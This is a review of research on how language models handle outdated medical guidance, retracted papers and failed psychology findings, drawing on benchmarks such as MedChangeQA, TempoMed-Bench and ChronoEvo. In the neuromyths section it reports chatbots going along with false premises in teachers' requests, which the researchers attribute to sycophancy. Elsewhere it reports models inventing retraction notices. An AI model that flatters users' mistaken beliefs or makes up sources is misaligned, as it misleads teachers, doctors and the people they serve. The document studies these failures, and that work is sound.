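*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) defines a *medical reversal* as a practice that randomized trials have found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. It covers 3,017 randomized trials published in three leading journals, mostly between 2003 and 2017, and identifies 396 reversals (13%). The share is 24% among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices rather than new treatments. This isn't an error rate for medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that they already doubt. The advice on infant sleep isn't a reversal under this definition, because nobody ran a randomized trial of it.

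One of the 396 concerned long compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, as did 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events were more common with the stockings, at 5% compared with 1%.

A single trial doesn't always settle a clinical question. Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked their list of reversals against systematic reviews, which gather the available studies on a question and assess them together. The reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and nobody had reviewed the other 78. A model that describes one of the unconfirmed reversals as disputed could therefore be accurate.

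### Reviews that changed their verdict

The international organization Cochrane publishes systematic reviews and updates many of them as new trials appear. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 Cochrane summaries from 2000 to early 2024. They had GPT-4o mini turn each summary into a question and label the summary's conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them. Those 512 questions make up the MedChangeQA test set. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked every label in it.

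The researchers put these questions to eight models closed-book, at a temperature of 0. The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3. These results are close to the 33.3% expected from picking one of the three labels at random.

A model's general habits could also produce differences of this size, even if it remembered no reviews at all. The label counts show how well a model would do if it gave the same answer to every question:

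| Answer given to every question | Matches the outdated verdict | Matches the latest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Refuted | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Not enough information | 46.3% | 31.3% |

This measure makes a model that often answers "insufficient evidence" look more outdated than one that often answers "yes", regardless of what either learned in training.

On 237 of the test's questions (46%), the old verdict was "not enough information" and a later review gave an answer. For example, reviewers in 2011 wanted better trials of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections, and by 2019 they judged that the drugs may reduce the risk. The earlier verdict fairly described what anyone knew at the time, so a model that repeats it is out of date but isn't repeating an overturned doctrine. On another 160 questions (31%), reviewers withdrew an earlier answer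 as insufficiently supported. They changed a yes to a no, or a no to a yes, on only the remaining 115 (22%).

Some individual answers are more convincing evidence than the percentages. In 2014 Cochrane reviewers strongly supported giving probiotics to premature babies to prevent necrotizing enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease. In the 2023 update, reviewers found the evidence too weak and called for larger trials. Mistral 24B answered that probiotics reduce the risk and cited the 2014 review. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily match the older guidance. Asked whether people with sickle cell disease should routinely take drugs to prevent malaria, Llama 3.3 answered "refuted". The old verdict was "not enough information" and the new one was "supported", so the answer matches neither, although Vladika and colleagues describe it as outdated.

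The full set of 16,501 questions gives better evidence that models are most accurate on older medicine. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' stated cutoffs in 2023 can't explain a decline that began years earlier, although their effective cutoffs may have been earlier than stated.

Vladika and colleagues looked for a cause in Dolma, the public collection of about 3 trillion tokens of text used to train OLMo 2. They counted how often each review's title appeared, and the average fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. These counts are limited evidence because Cochrane often keeps the same title when it updates a review, and a page that names a review may be criticizing it. OLMo 2 gave outdated verdicts less often than any other model in the study, and it matched the latest verdicts slightly better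 than the old ones. So in the only model whose training text they could search, the abundance of old reviews did not produce a clear preference for old conclusions.

### Old and new guidelines side by side

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared old and new advice more directly. They gathered successive guidelines from the same organization on the same subject. They then used language models to pick out recommendations that had changed and write 721 multiple-choice questions about them, called TempoMed-Bench. Each question describes a clinical situation and names the newer guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong recommendations found in neither guideline, and "I don't know".

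| Model | Current | Outdated | Two other wrong options | "I don't know" | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one about five times in six. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have picked it one time in three. GPT-4o scored low mostly because it often answered "I don't know." When it did choose a recommendation, it chose the current one 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

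The models' strong tendency to choose the outdated option is better evidence of outdated knowledge than the MedChangeQA percentages, but part of it may come from how language models wrote the questions. In a question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, both the current and the outdated options describe an electronic checklist. Of the other two options, one keeps paper checklists and the other removes human verification altogether, which few readers would choose. A model that remembered neither guideline could still have narrowed the choice to the current and outdated options.

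Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which would fit the counts from Dolma. But because there was no sharp drop at the cutoffs, the models probably drew some correct answers from sources other than the guidelines, such as earlier trials or clues in the answer options.

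### Asking for the old advice

The researchers then changed only the year in each question, so that the outdated recommendation became the correct answer. For example, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline based diagnosis on body mass index alone, but its 2024 guideline also required a measure of body fat, such as waist size. A model asked about the 2022 guideline should answer that body mass index is enough. The models tested were only 25% to 54% as accurate on old guidelines as on current ones.

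Guan and colleagues suggest that training may have erased the old guidelines from the models. The models may also have answered without regard to the year. A model that had learned both versions but always gave the newer one would do well on the original questions and badly on these.

A further test only partly supports this explanation. The researchers took guidelines with one old and one new version. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked models whether they agreed with each version's recommendation, according to the latest guideline in force that year. GPT-5 accepted only the newer recommendation for every year in 12.7% of cases, as one would expect if it ignored dates. It switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78.2%. Some of that irregularity may be random, because GPT-5 was the only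 model the researchers did not run at a temperature of 0. The standard was also strict, since all 54 answers in a case had to fit a pattern.

These results seem to conflict with the first study, in which models often gave old verdicts. The wording of the questions can explain much of the difference. TempoMed-Bench names a guideline and its year, which points the model toward the newest version, and the model only has to recognize the current recommendation among the options. A MedChangeQA question gives no date, so the model may answer from whichever reviews its training text mentioned most. The MedChangeQA results are also too close to chance to establish a general preference for old verdicts.

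Both studies' results are consistent with a model that has learned many statements about a treatment but little about when each one applied. Such a model could give current advice when a question names a recent guideline and older advice when it doesn't. Doctors usually don't name a guideline when they ask about a patient, so TempoMed-Bench may overstate how often they would get current advice.

### When the new guideline is in the prompt

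A model can also give outdated or incomplete advice when the prompt includes the new evidence. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a test built from 1,709 changes in guideline recommendations. Each prompt contained the old recommendation, its year and passages from the updated guideline, and asked the model to revise the recommendation. The main results therefore show how models handle text that a user supplies, and reveal little about what they learned in training.

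GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it recognized the change, was clinically correct and fully incorporated the new recommendation. The best of the 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the changes, was clinically correct on 91.6% and fully incorporated 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers studied in more detail, scored 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%.

Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the changes, but it wrongly kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it left out a detail, such as which patients the recommendation covers, or misstated how strong the recommendation was. The prompt asked for a concise answer, and the model did worse when the new recommendation was long, so some omissions may come from keeping the answer short.

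ChronoEvo contains relatively few overturned doctrines. The largest group of changes, 541 of them, added recommendations that weren't in the earlier guideline. Only 73 replaced one recommendation with another, and 75 withdrew one. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of the replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract the changes, verify them and grade the answers. As a check, two surgeons reviewed 300 of the answers without seeing its grades. They judged that 92.3% recognized the change and 52.0% fully incorporated it, a somewhat wider gap than GPT-5 found. Of the 144 answers they considered incomplete, 61 were also clinically incorrect. But the surgeons specialized in orthopedics and cardiac surgery, and the answers covered many other fields.

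### Search and prompting

Searching for newer documents helped in some tests and not in others. Vladika and colleagues added to each MedChangeQA question the summary of the first result from PubMed, the main database of medical papers. They scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many of a model's verdicts are right with how many of the correct verdicts it finds. The five models' scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but none got above 42.2. This was a fairly weak form of search, because the first result isn't necessarily the latest Cochrane review, or even a good study.

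Guan and colleagues also tried more elaborate systems, in which a model runs several searches and reads the results. With the tool collection ToolUniverse, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on old ones. (The 79.7% is higher than GPT-5's score in the table above, and is about what that score would be without its unusable and "I don't know" answers.) With another system, Biomni, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed with either system.

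In one failure, the system found the correct guideline on a type of stomach and bowel tumor but still gave the wrong answer about follow-up. Guan and colleagues blame conflicting documents from the other searches. A simpler possibility is that the model never saw the recommendation, since the search record shows that the system fetched only the guideline's abstract, which doesn't mention a follow-up schedule.

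Telling a model to trust the newer evidence had a small effect. When Zeng and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated guideline, the share of answers containing outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of guideline changes it fully incorporated rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. That would make sense if most of its failures were omissions, because an instruction to prefer new advice doesn't require a model to include every detail.

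### Retraining

Developers can also change the model itself. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for recommendations in current American cancer guidelines that Qwen3-4B rejected. They turned the contrast between each recommendation and what the model would have advised instead into training questions, presenting the same material in several formats. The most successful was the extended matching question, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers and the model has to match each patient to the right recommendation.

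SEER-Bench tested the effect of retraining with 1,992 cases in which a model must classify how far a cancer has spread. HealthBench Professional, which is based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots, checked whether retraining had damaged other abilities.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | SEER-Bench accuracy | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuned on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
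| Fine-tuned on short-answer questions | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Knowledge editing means changing a model's responses about particular facts while trying to leave its other responses unchanged. RECIPE, one of the two editing methods, nearly matched fine-tuning on the cancer cases, but both methods cut the broader score by more than half. Fine-tuning brought this small model close to the much larger GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% on SEER-Bench without special training.

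The gain doesn't prove that new knowledge replaced old. Huang and colleagues counted any answer that conflicted with the current guideline as the model's old knowledge, even if no earlier guideline had recommended it. Training on thousands of cancer cases might improve a model's staging even if no guideline had changed. The study also did not test whether the retrained model gives better treatment advice. Most of the researchers work for Xunfei Healthcare, which develops medical AI.

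On a second benchmark, MedGUIDE, the retrained model's score on lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. Huang and colleagues say this is because the benchmark's answers follow guidelines that have since changed a great deal, so it marks current advice as wrong. On SEER-Bench's lung cancer cases, the same retraining raised accuracy from 44.8% to 58.4%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did slightly better than the retrained model on SEER-Bench overall, matched 85.1% of MedGUIDE's supposedly outdated lung cancer answers. Either Gemini was giving old treatment advice, or many of those answers are still correct and the retrained model had become worse at some lung cancer questions.

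## Retracted papers treated as sound evidence

In a *retraction*, a journal withdraws a paper without putting a new finding in its place, whereas a medical society that revises a guideline gives doctors new advice to replace the old. The journal usually posts a short notice and marks the article's page, but the paper often stays online. A retraction is the clearest official sign that something is wrong with a study, but most mistaken findings are never retracted, including many that other researchers failed to reproduce.

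A retracted paper isn't always false. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) lists five main reasons for retraction: plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, fraud and honest mistakes. Only fraud and mistakes undermine the findings. In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a paper on a famous trial of the Mediterranean diet because of errors in how patients were assigned to diets, and published a corrected analysis that reached a similar conclusion. Even fraud doesn't prove a claim false, since a drug may work although someone faked the evidence for it.

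### Why the notice gets lost

Scientists continue to cite retracted papers, mostly without a warning. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

Studies disagree about how much a retraction reduces citations. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with similar unretracted ones and reports that the most cited retracted papers lose the most citations. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports that papers that got a lot of media attention gained citations after retraction, perhaps partly from critics.

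Nobody changes the earlier citations after a paper is retracted. Suppose other articles cite a study 200 times before its retraction and 50 times afterward. At Hsiao and Schneider's rate, about 3 of the 250 citations would mention the retraction. A language model's training data would also include the original paper, the news reports and perhaps a textbook summary, but only one short retraction notice, which may not repeat the claim.

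Wikipedia editors are slow to correct citations of retracted papers. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 such citations in the English edition. About 72% needed a correction because editors had added them before the retraction, or afterwards without a warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years, and longer when the paper had many academic citations. Old copies of Wikipedia also remain in training collections after editors have fixed the live page.

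The retracted papers themselves are in the training text too. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a search for 38,422 of them in peS2o, an open collection of academic papers for training language models. The collection contained about a third of the retracted papers overall and nearly half of the retracted papers in health and biology.

### Joachim Boldt and starch infusions

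Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist, was a leading authority on hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors infused to restore blood volume in surgery and intensive care. In 2011, journals retracted 88 of his publications for lack of ethics approval, and investigators determined that several were fabricated (Wiedermann, 2014, *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch*). By 2026, he had 240 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*.

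By then, starch had appeared in several treatment guidelines. *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta et al., 2013) combined the trials comparing starch with other fluids in critically ill patients, first including Boldt's seven and then excluding them, to see what his work had contributed.

| Trials included | Patients | Risk of death with starch, relative to other fluids | 95% confidence interval |
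|---|---|---|---|
| All, including Boldt's | 10,880 | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| Without Boldt's | 10,290 | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.17 |

The estimate barely changed, because Boldt's trials supplied about 5% of the patients. But without those trials the whole confidence interval was above 1, so the review's conclusion went from no clear effect on deaths to a significant increase. Starch also raised the risk of kidney failure by 27%. In June 2013 a committee of the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending sales of starch infusions.

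Boldt was only partly to blame for the error. CRD's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*, a summary from the University of York, lists reviews that had questioned starch since 1998, and Wiedermann notes that many people attribute starch's popularity to marketing. Large trials published in 2012 did much to settle the dispute. A model trained on the literature of 2010 would have learned from a debate in which one side's evidence was partly invented.

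The seven trials that Zarychanski and colleagues removed had not been retracted. MDedge's *Hydroxyethyl starch riskier in acute fluid resuscitation* explains that they were published before 1999, the cutoff for the misconduct investigation. A developer who deleted every retracted paper from a training collection in 2013 would have kept all seven.

The same developer would also have kept Boldt's review articles. Journals waited until 2026 to retract reviews from 2002, 2006 and 2007 that relied on his retracted studies. Some of the recent retractions rest on a general loss of trust. The University of Giessen, his former employer, recommended retracting every article for which he was the responsible author, even without explicit evidence of falsification. Martin Tramèr, a former journal editor, told Retraction Watch that he could not see why some of these papers had to be retracted, or why the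 retractions came so late.

### Rating the quality of retracted papers

Thelwall and colleagues tested whether a model would bring up a retraction without being asked. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 papers and asked it to grade their research quality by the standards of Britain's national research assessment, in which four stars means world leading. The prompt did not mention retraction "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall explains in Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*.

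Journals had retracted about four-fifths of the papers, and the rest had corrections, formal expressions of concern or public criticism. All had attracted unusual attention in the news, on Wikipedia or on social media, so the model's training data may well have included discussion of their problems. The model graded each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. It gave 73% of the papers an average of between three and four stars.

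The model's knowledge cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the papers first drew serious criticism after it. The task may explain more, since a model asked to grade an abstract is likely to judge the abstract alone. A human reviewer in a hurry might not look up the paper's history either. The researchers also accidentally submitted two papers with the retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have scored them low because it understood the notices, or because the notices contained no research to grade.

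In a second test, the researchers took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 7 of 610 called it false. Other studies may support some of the claims, so the two-thirds figure isn't an error rate. But the model endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, even though the species was based on a single forged fossil and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012.

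Three of the five claims that the model doubted every time were about COVID-19 and ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. Chatbots showed a similar pattern on race-based medicine, doing best on misinformation that had been widely publicized.

### Asking directly

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 of the same papers and asked directly whether each had been retracted, why, and what the notice said. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B denied the retraction in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%.

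All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted. Unrelated guesses at the same rates would have agreed on fewer than one, so the models had retained some information about the retractions. But their explanations were usually wrong. Many of the answers that denied a retraction gave the reason that nothing in the supplied text indicated one, so the models may have searched the abstract for a notice instead of trying to recall one.

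Thelwall also tested 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, from eight journals. When the models got the full text, they wrongly reported a retraction 55 times, correctly denied one 48,977 times, and gave no usable answer 46,968 times. With only the title and abstract, they made 28 false reports and 48,803 correct denials. Some false reports included a detailed retraction notice that the model had made up.

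A user therefore has reason to check any paper that a model flags as retracted, but can take almost no assurance from the absence of a flag. Suppose a reading list has 1,000 papers, of which 10 have been retracted. At the models' average rates for titles and abstracts, a model would flag one or two of the ten and probably no more than one of the sound papers. Removing the flagged papers would leave about 998, including eight or nine retracted ones, so the share of retracted papers would fall only from 1% to about 0.85%.

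The low rate of false alarms is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "no" would have had none. Konradin Metze and colleagues found far more false alarms in a harder test, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted papers by Boldt, 50 papers by Boldt that had not been retracted, and 32 papers by other researchers named J. Boldt.

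On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of papers by other people named Boldt. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation, and even on the surname. Suspicion of Boldt's own papers had some basis, since journals have continued to retract them. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, some called papers "worth double-checking" instead of giving a verdict.

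### Tools that search

A tool with internet access could look up a paper's status. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. The papers were the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they requested an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. A tool passed only if all five answers were acceptable.

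| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers included in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three, which are sold as research tools, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them search fixed databases that miss recent retractions. A search system can't discount a withdrawn study if the document it retrieves doesn't mention the withdrawal. Chauhan (2026) raises the same problem in *Dead Science Walking* about AI systems that do scientific research.

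The test used 15 papers, so small differences between tools mean little, and all the versions tested are more than a year old. The scoring counted an answer as wrong if it called a retracted paper "heavily criticized", yet a tool could pass the overview questions because it failed to find the paper. One of the ten most cited papers was the Mediterranean diet trial, whose main conclusion survived its retraction, so a tool that repeated that conclusion would not have misled anyone much about diet.

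Before the user sees an answer, software could check every paper the model cites against a database that marks retractions, without relying on the model's judgment. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that the research index OpenAlex contained 397 of 400 randomly chosen retracted papers and correctly marked 392 of them as retracted. Until 2026, though, this check would not have flagged Boldt's reviews.

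### Removing a claim from a model

When a model states a retracted finding from memory and cites nothing, there is no reference to check. Developers could instead try to remove the finding through further training, a method called *unlearning*. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried this with 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims, trained a model to stop giving the right answers to one set, and tested it on both. If training had removed the claims, the model should do badly on both sets.

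They used two main methods. Gradient difference makes the unwanted answers less probable while keeping the answers to other questions probable. Negative preference optimization treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid, and the version shown here also trains on answers to keep. The last column shows the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model | Questions used in training | Reworded questions | General knowledge |
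|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, original | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| After gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| After preference optimization | 62.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| After gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| After preference optimization | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

In the first three attempts, the model lost many of the answers it had trained on but could still answer most of the reworded questions. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly suppress particular wordings without removing the claim.

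The apparent exception in the last row probably isn't a clean removal. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so a model that had only forgotten the claims should have scored well above 12.8% by guessing. The actual model had more likely learned to avoid the right answers or to give unusable ones, and its general knowledge score also fell by almost 14 points. When the researchers swapped the two sets and trained OLMo on the other one, gradient difference carried over better to the untrained questions, cutting accuracy on them from 87.9% to 54.9%. But accuracy on questions about related earlier papers also fell, from 87.3% to 68.3%.

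These models were small, and larger ones may respond differently. Even removing Boldt's trials from a model perfectly would not give doctors what they need, because they could not then use the model to learn that an old review in favor of starch depended on those trials.

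## Psychology findings that failed to replicate

Many findings that fail to replicate come from honest, accurately reported studies, so journals rarely retract them. In the 2010s, researchers discovered that a large share of published psychology findings were of this kind.

### The replication crisis

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published the results of repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the repeats produced one, and the effects in the repeats were on average about half as large as in the originals. The teams judged that they had reproduced 39% of the original results. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) cites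 this 39% figure. These failures, and similar ones in other fields, became known as the replication crisis.

One famous finding that failed to replicate was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues put hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some could eat the cookies, while others had to resist them and eat radishes instead. The radish eaters then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for the cookie eaters.

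Hundreds of supporting studies followed. A 2010 review led by Martin Hagger combined 198 tests and estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Six years later, Hagger led a project in which 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an effect of about 0.04. Baumeister objected that the new task was a poor test of self-control, but other replications also failed. Aether Mug's *Famous Cognitive Psychology Experiments that Failed to Replicate* also lists the claim that sugar restores willpower. Greenberg writes in *Debunking 6 Popular Psychology Myths* that all that remains of the idea is ordinary fatigue, boredom and frustration.

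### Publication bias

The 198 tests could agree with one another and still be wrong because of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish significant results and of researchers not to submit the rest. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) name publication bias and studies with too few subjects as common reasons why effects don't reappear in new data.

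Psychologists often express an effect as the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on two groups of 50 people. Their estimates scatter around 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.2, so an estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 0.39. About 17% of the teams get such a result. If journals publish only those, the published estimates average about 0.5, two and a half times the true effect, even though every paper reports its own result accurately.

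Now suppose there is no effect. About 2.5% of the teams still get a significant result in the expected direction, and their estimates average about 0.47. Someone who reads only the journals sees nearly the same average estimate in both cases, and can't count the teams that failed to find an effect.

A language model is in the same position as that reader. Unlike weak chess players' blunders, these errors all skew in the same direction and don't cancel out, so training on more papers would only increase the probability a model assigns to the inflated figure.

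### Direct questions about discredited findings

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, includes a few questions about famous psychology findings that failed to replicate. One question is what law of human psychology Baumeister's ego depletion experiments established. Others are about Amy Cuddy's work on "power poses", which supposedly showed that expansive postures make people feel and act more powerful, and John Bargh's study in which words associated with old age supposedly made students walk more slowly. The benchmark's answer is that these experiments established no law, because they don't replicate.

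Early chat models usually accepted the premise. In examples from *Truth Forest* (2023), LLaMA 2-Chat answered that Baumeister had established "the law of psychological ego depletion" and that Bargh had "conclusively established the law of priming". *Truth Forest* and *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) shifted the models' internal activity in directions associated with true answers. This corrected the answers to 10 of the benchmark's 19 psychology questions in *Truth Forest* and 7 in *Inference-Time Intervention*. One altered model answered that Baumeister's experiments "did not establish any specific law".

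The corrected answers might mean that the models had learned about the failed replications but didn't say so. However, the answers about Baumeister and Cuddy don't mention replication, and almost any single experiment could fairly be said to have established no law. The intervention may have just made the models more willing to deny things. To find out, researchers could ask the same loaded question about an experiment that did replicate.

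These models are three years old, and later ones handle direct questions better. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested language models on 50 misconceptions from a well-known book, such as the beliefs that people are either left-brained or right-brained and that handwriting reveals personality. The models accepted fewer of the myths than people did, although users could sway the models.

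### Neuromyths in lesson plans

Researchers can use teachers' questions to compare a model's statements about a claim with how it uses the claim. *Neuromyths* are false beliefs about the brain and learning. The best known is that pupils learn better when lessons match their "learning style", such as visual or auditory. Studies rarely find much benefit from this, but in a 2012 survey 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers believed it. Teachers in the survey who knew more facts about the brain also believed more of the myths, perhaps because they had learned both from the same reading.

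In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested three free chatbots on 20 neuromyths in 2025. They first asked whether each statement was correct. Then they made requests for help that assumed the myth was true, such as asking for teaching resources for "my visual learners". They gave each chatbot every prompt 14 times. They counted a response to a request for help as an error if it didn't point out the misconception.

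| Prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this statement correct?" | 27.1% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Request that assumes the myth | 65.0% | 66.4% | 51.1% |
| Same request, asking for an answer based on scientific evidence | 55.7% | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Same request, asking the model to correct unsupported assumptions | 24.3% | 21.1% | 13.7% |

Teachers typically get 40–60% of such statements wrong, so the chatbots did better on direct questions. Some of the chatbots' remaining errors depend on what the list counts as a myth. For example, the list includes the claim that stimulus-rich surroundings improve preschool children's brains, which many careful readers might accept.

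Ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the failures on requests, because the last row shows that the chatbots could identify the misconception once the user asked them to look for one. Richter and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. Asking for scientific evidence helped much less, possibly because it can be read as a request for research that supports the plan.

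Not all these errors would harm pupils. Diagrams suggested for visual learners may suit the whole class. But another request asked which subjects to stop teaching 13-year-olds because a critical period had passed, and a chatbot that went along with it could do harm. Richter and colleagues recorded whether the chatbot challenged the myth, but not what it advised. They also did not test requests based on sound assumptions, so the instruction that worked best may also make chatbots object needlessly.

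Neuromyths are mostly mistakes that teachers make and researchers reject, whereas many research psychologists believed in ego depletion. A comparable test of ego depletion would have a dieter ask how to save willpower for the evening, or a manager ask what time of day staff should make hard decisions. None of these studies includes such questions.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

A model that could judge evidence well might identify doubtful findings before anyone repeated the experiments. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 14 studies from Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 classic and recent experiments on large samples. Nine of the 14 had replicated and five had not.

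The researchers had each model answer the experiment's questions 1,000 times, as if it were a participant, and ran the original statistical test on the answers. In one experiment, people are more willing to travel 20 minutes to save $20 when the item costs $30 than when it costs $250. If the simulated answers showed the original effect, the researchers counted that as a prediction that the study would replicate, though they didn't ask the models for a forecast.

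Saynova and colleagues report F1 scores for predicting successful replication. With each model at its best main setting, Mistral 7B scored 77%, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B scored 67%, and Qwen 2 7B scored 55%. But predicting that all 14 studies would replicate would score 78%.

Mistral's result came from the 11 studies for which it gave usable answers. Its scores imply that it was right about eight of them: five of the seven that replicated and three of the four that didn't. Always predicting success would have been right about seven but would have caught none of the failures, which are what a researcher wants to find, so Mistral's predictions were somewhat useful. But with so few studies, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 39% to 94%.

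Two choices in the study also favored the models. For the headline scores, the researchers picked the best of several temperatures for each model after seeing the results. When a model's answers were too similar to calculate an effect, they counted this as a prediction that the finding would not replicate, so a model could get credit for identifying a doubtful finding just because its answers barely varied.

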